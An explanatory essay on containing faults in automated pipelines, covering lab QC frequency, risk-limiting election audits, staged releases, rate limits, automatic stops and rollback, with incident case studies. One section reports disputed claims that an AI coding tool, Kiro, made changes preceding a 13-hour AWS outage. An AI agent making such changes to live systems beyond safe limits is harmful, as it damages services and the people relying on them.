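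A laboratory can also hold back its results until the next check passes. It would then release only the 30 final errors and hold back the other 120. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes this as a way for laboratories that run continuously to release only reliable results. However, it delays results, which could harm a patient with a suspected heart attack.

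When results are held until the next check passes, medium-sized faults do the most damage. A large fault fails the next check before any results go out, while a tiny one gets past many checks but hardly changes any result. In Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's example, where errors of up to 10% are allowed and a check follows every 50 patients, the most damaging fault shifts results by 4.7%. A more precise machine makes such shifts easier to spot. Reducing the random variation in one test by about a sixth let the laboratory check after every 394 patients instead of every 57, with the same limit on bad results.

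Laboratories have been slow to set the frequency of controls by risk. Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams point out in *Frequency of QC Testing* that US rules set the minimum by time, requiring controls at least once on each day of testing. *Internal quality control* reports a 2017 survey of laboratories on five continents, in which 49% ran controls once a day and only 14% set the frequency by the risk to patients.

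Counting patients also has a weakness, because a laboratory that runs few tests can go too long between checks. *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a chart based on Parvin's measure to set check intervals for urgent blood tests, mostly for heart problems, in five Chinese laboratories. The chart allowed 45 samples between checks for the least reliable methods and 1,000 for the best. One laboratory had an excellent method but ran only six of these tests a day, so its next check would have come after 167 days.

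The chart's target is at most one unacceptable result per fault. A fault that spoiled every result would affect an average of 500 samples before the next check, so the target can only refer to final errors. The rest count as correctible, but correcting a heart test result three months late does little for the patient. Xiao and colleagues also calculated the cost of keeping a daily check, since guidelines usually require one. A pipeline with little traffic likewise needs a check after a set number of items or days, whichever comes first.

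### Counting ballots until the evidence is strong enough

All of these schemes fix the sample size in advance. In a risk-limiting election audit, people instead examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines the risk as the greatest chance that an audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which would correct it. The 95% describes the procedure, so it isn't the probability that a particular reported winner is the right one. If the outcome is correct, an unlucky sample can still lead to a full count, but that wastes only time and money.

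Suppose the machines report that A beat B by 60% to 40%. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.2 for each vote for A and by 0.8 for each vote for B. Each multiplier is twice the candidate's reported share. With a risk limit of 5%, they can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If 90 of the first 150 ballots are for A, the score is 1.2^90 × 0.8^60, or about 20.5, and the audit ends. If only 80 are for A, the score is about 0.36 and they have to continue.

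The rule is safe because the score is unlikely to reach 20 if A didn't win. In a tie, votes for A and B are equally likely, so each ballot multiplies the score by 1 on average. A score that starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If A lost, the chance is even smaller. Auditors can check the score after every ballot without weakening this guarantee, which isn't true of an ordinary statistical test.

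Close races require checking far more ballots. A 60–40 result takes about 150 ballots on average, while a 51–49 result takes about 15,000. A margin one-tenth the size needs about a hundred times the sample.

Auditors can avoid most of this work if the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot. Suppose again that the reported result is a win for A by 51% to 49%. Misreading one ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, so if A didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 1 ballot in 100. In that case, a random sample of 299 ballots would have at least a 95% chance of including a misread one. If all 299 match their records, the audit can stop. Otherwise, the auditors may have to draw more.

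Such audits also depend on an accurate list of where the ballots are. Auditors draw their sample from this list, so ballots missing from it can't be selected. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) warns that the most efficient methods are extremely sensitive to errors in the list. If the listed batch sizes are off by about as much as the winner's margin, the audit's guarantee can fail. The paper proposes testing the list statistically and accounting for its possible errors in the risk limit.

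The 2009 paper describes its four California audits as the only risk-limiting audits known at the time. A much larger audit followed Georgia's presidential election in November 2020, which Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point among roughly five million votes. Under the scoring rule above, a sample would have needed about a million ballots on average. Election workers instead counted every ballot by hand and confirmed that Biden had won. They also found about 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that staff had never scanned, which a check of only the machines' records would have missed.

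The owner of a batch of web pages could use the same scoring to decide whether to publish it. Suppose the owner normally expects 0.5% of pages to be wrong and wants at most a 5% chance of publishing a batch in which 2% or more are wrong. The reviewer multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98 for each correct page and by 0.005/0.02 for each wrong one, and approves the batch when the score reaches 20. With no errors, that takes 198 pages, and each error adds about 90 more. If the score never reaches 20, someone has to check the whole batch.

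The guarantee covers only errors that the reviewer recognises. If the reviewer misses half of all errors, the owner's 2% limit is effectively a 4% limit. Election auditors have an easier task, since most marks on a paper ballot are clear enough that two people would agree on them.

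## What limits the damage before a reviewer sees it?

Even frequent checks come too late for a fault that spreads within seconds. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would still have lost about $50 million if someone had spotted the fault at once and taken five minutes to stop the trading.

Four measures can limit the harm while people are still finding out what is wrong. A pipeline's owner can release changes in stages, cap how much the pipeline may change at once, have software stop it automatically, and keep a good earlier version to restore.

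### Staged release

Most incidents at Google start with a release of new software or settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. Google uses staged releases, in which one part of a service, called the canary, gets the change first and the rest serves as the control. If the canary does clearly worse than the control, software halts the release and restores the old version, or contacts a person.

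In the chapter's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. That rise is easy to miss in the overall error rate, so Google measures the two versions separately. It advises against simply comparing the service before and after a change, since something else may have changed in the meantime.

Suppose a pipeline is about to rewrite 10 million web pages and starts with 10,000 of them. The table shows how many pages each of three possible faults would break on average.

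| Pages rewritten so far | Fault in 1 page in 1,000 | Fault in 1 page in 10,000 | Fault in 1 page in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A fault that breaks 1 page in 1,000 will almost certainly appear in the first stage, where it breaks about ten pages. A fault that breaks 1 in 100,000 will break no pages in that stage nine times in ten, but it would almost certainly appear by the third stage, after breaking about ten pages instead of 100.

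These figures assume that somebody or something recognises every broken page, and that pages don't normally break. If 0.5% of pages are wrong anyway, the first stage contains about 50 errors without the fault and 60 with it. Chance alone produces 60 or more about 9% of the time. If the first stage has 100,000 pages, it contains about 500 errors without the fault and 600 with it, and chance would almost never produce that gap. The team can also count a kind of failure that should never happen, such as a page with no text. Ten cases in the first stage are then more than enough to reveal the fault.

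Evidence that staged release works in practice comes mostly from companies that use it. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports an estimate by Waze, Google's navigation app, that the method can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Even if the estimate is right, three-quarters of Waze's incidents would still need some other protection.

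### Faults that appear late

Performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour can look healthy. Microsoft had a severe case on 12 November 2026, when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. The cause was an update to the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to those services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the update had gone through a staged release over several weeks and then run worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble.

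The update made parts of a program hold each other up while waiting for the same resource. The delays were worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run most of its load tests on weaker ones, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Then Teams traffic moved to this gateway from another one while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service because of an unrelated problem. That shortage alone would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16%.

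When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, at least in North America. NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July* reports that Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units to contain failures, but a separate fault stopped this protection from working.

Search indexing causes a different kind of delay, because a stray noindex tag removes a page from Google only when Googlebot next visits it. If Googlebot visits each page every 40 days, a test that adds the tag to 10,000 pages would remove about 250 of them in the first day and about 1,750 in the first week, which is much easier to notice. The owner can wait a week at each stage, or have a program check the pages directly for the tag, which takes seconds.

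Waiting also has risks, particularly for security fixes. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) points out that a longer test leaves a known weakness open for longer, and that attackers may start to exploit some weaknesses within days. CrowdStrike had a similar reason for sending its content files to every customer at once. It now sends them to successively larger groups of machines, withdraws them if problems appear, and gives customers more control over when they arrive. This method suits a fault like the one in July 2024, because the affected machines crashed soon after the file reached them, but it would do much less against a fault like Microsoft's.

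### Limits on rate and size

A limit on speed gives people time to respond. Suppose a pipeline can rewrite all 200,000 pages of a site in ten minutes, and staff need half an hour to act on an alert. A bad template will spoil the entire site before they can act. If the owner limits the pipeline to 5,000 pages an hour, it will spoil only 2,500 in that time. But a correct update to the whole site will then take 40 hours, so the owner may want to raise the limit once the first few thousand pages have passed their checks.

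A limit on size suits actions that are normally small. For example, a script that retires old machines could require a second person's approval to erase more than 20. That would have stopped Google's automation from erasing the disks of a whole network instead of those in one rack. The limit has to cover the total over a period as well as each request, or the script could erase 20 machines a thousand times.

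The SEC's market access rule has required US stockbrokers to use such limits since 2011. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's software must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The rule also covers bursts of orders over a short period and apparent duplicates. The broker has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

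The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The case therefore shows what can happen when a firm lacks effective limits, but it provides little evidence of how well limits work at brokers that have them.

In May 2022, a trader at the bank Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold shares in small portions and had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The controls stopped most of the erroneous order, but the bank still sold 24 times the intended amount. The trader had seen a long list of warnings but could dismiss them without reading them all, so a firm limit on the order's total value would have helped more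 than another warning.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

An automatic stop halts a process when a measurement goes outside its normal range. US share trading has had several since the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges now keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

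During the flash crash, an exchange's software paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover. The pause may have stopped the fall, but nobody can say what the price would have done without it.

Pauses can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. When a fund's shares were not trading normally, traders struggled to work out what the fund was worth. Price bands mainly protect other investors from extreme prices, so a broker depends on its own limits for protection. The bands would have been a poor defence for Knight, which moved the price by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks where it built up unwanted positions.

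When faults are rare, false stops can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a software team makes 1,000 releases, of which ten are faulty, and an automatic stop catches 90% of the faulty ones but also halts 5% of the good ones. It will stop nine faulty releases and about 50 good ones. If a false stop costs $200 in staff time and each fault would have cost $20,000, the team spends about $10,000 on false stops to avoid $180,000 of damage. But after a few weeks in which most stops are false, staff may start to override them without checking the release.

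Adding measurements makes it more likely that a false alarm will halt a good release. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 12 of them will halt 11% of good releases, and 50 will halt 39%. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen. It prefers measurements of problems that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow replies, and warns that noisy ones, such as processor use, can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

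A stop is least disruptive when the rest of the pipeline can run without the part that stops. In *AI in the Pipeline*, Rao (2025), a software engineer, describes adding an LLM to his company's release process to comment on code. Releases then took 18 to 22 minutes instead of about eight. He moved the LLM out of the main sequence and added a stop that switched it off if it became too slow or expensive and kept it off until someone reset it. After that, a false stop meant the team lost only some optional comments.

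The sample script in his article also shows why stops need testing. It has a 30-second limit but checks the time only after the LLM has replied. If the LLM took ten minutes, the script would wait ten minutes and then discard the reply.

### Going back to the last good state

Rollback works best when the fault is new, because a release tool can easily undo a recent change. Microsoft's normal tools couldn't quickly undo a faulty change from July, so its engineers had to write a new update that returned the code to its earlier state. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and put it back into service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

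At 19:20 UTC on 12 November, Microsoft realised that missing servers, rather than a surge in traffic, were causing the problem. The first repairs took effect on part of the system 12 hours later. Requests had piled up in the meantime and overwhelmed some servers as soon as they came back. Recovery therefore needs to be staged too, with servers returning in groups and traffic rising gradually.

Cloudflare rebuilt much of its process around rollback after a second outage. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 5 December 2025, 17 days after Cloudflare's bad bot-detection file, another near-instant global settings change disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company's repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", ended in spring 2026. Most settings changes now spread gradually, while software monitors their effects and reverses the changes if something goes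 wrong.

If Cloudflare's software can't read a new file, it is now supposed to keep using the old one. If it has no usable old file, it either carries on without the feature or blocks traffic, depending on which does less harm. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to carry on, since letting some bots through is better than taking websites offline. A payment system might reasonably refuse payments it can't check.

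Customers on free plans receive some changes first, which protects paying customers but leaves the free ones with more of the risk. Even with staging, the company started more than 50 releases of a single system in one week.

Cloudflare says the change behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its software detected the failure. That seems likely, because the old file still worked and the new one failed visibly. But this is the company's own prediction, and a few months without a similar outage can't confirm it, because such failures were rare even before the programme.

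### Outages after AI-assisted changes

AI coding tools can increase the number of changes that need these protections. The best-known outages linked to these tools happened at Amazon, which disputes much of the press coverage. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after engineers let an AI tool called Kiro make changes. A senior employee told the Financial Times that two outages had been linked to AI errors.

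Amazon blamed the December outage on a user's mistake with access controls. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company's statement, which described a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and denied that a second event had affected AWS. The company then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an AI agent has the access.

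The next dispute concerned four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the phrase before a meeting about the incidents. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

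Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews of each change. Both accounts could be true if the two reviews were required whether or not an engineer had used AI.

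It is unclear from these accounts how much AI contributed, but Amazon says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limits and staged release are therefore needed at least as much as another approval, because a second reviewer may catch some bad changes but can't contain the ones that get through.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. A large share would probably also report outages caused by human-written code, so the figure doesn't show which kind fails more often.

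AI can also contribute to outages without writing any code. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 weaknesses, compared with 63 a year earlier, and AI tools account for much of the general increase in discoveries. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes outages caused by some of the resulting fixes. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage that month. According to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*, nobody has linked AI to a failure the day after Microsoft's outage that halted all US flight departures for more than four hours.

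### What a person needs to stop a system

The automatic measures will miss some faults, and then someone has to stop the pipeline by hand. An alert must reach a person who will recognise it as urgent, which Knight's 97 unread emails did not. It also has to arrive by a route that doesn't depend on the failing system. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it, and only a handful of people had emergency access. The company has since built backup routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

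The person who gets the alert also needs the authority to act on it. A written rule can provide this, for example by letting anyone on duty stop the pipeline without permission when more than 1% of new pages fail. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, but if managers punish people for them, the next person will wait until they are certain, which may take hours.

A team can find out whether its stop works only by using it. Suppose a pipeline sends 1,000 emails a minute through an outside company, which has 30,000 waiting in its queue. Stopping the pipeline keeps new emails out of the queue, but the 30,000 still go out over the next half hour unless someone can cancel them at the outside company. A stop can also leave work half finished, such as when a shop has charged a customer but not sent the order to the warehouse. A drill on a small part of the system would reveal both problems.

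Finally, the person needs to know which actions they can't undo. Restoring a web page is easy, although its return to Google's results may take weeks. Recovering a payment depends on the person who received it. Data erased from a disk with no backup is lost, and a letter accusing someone of fraud does harm before a correction arrives. The owner can delay such actions by an hour, so that a person who stops the pipeline in time can still cancel them.
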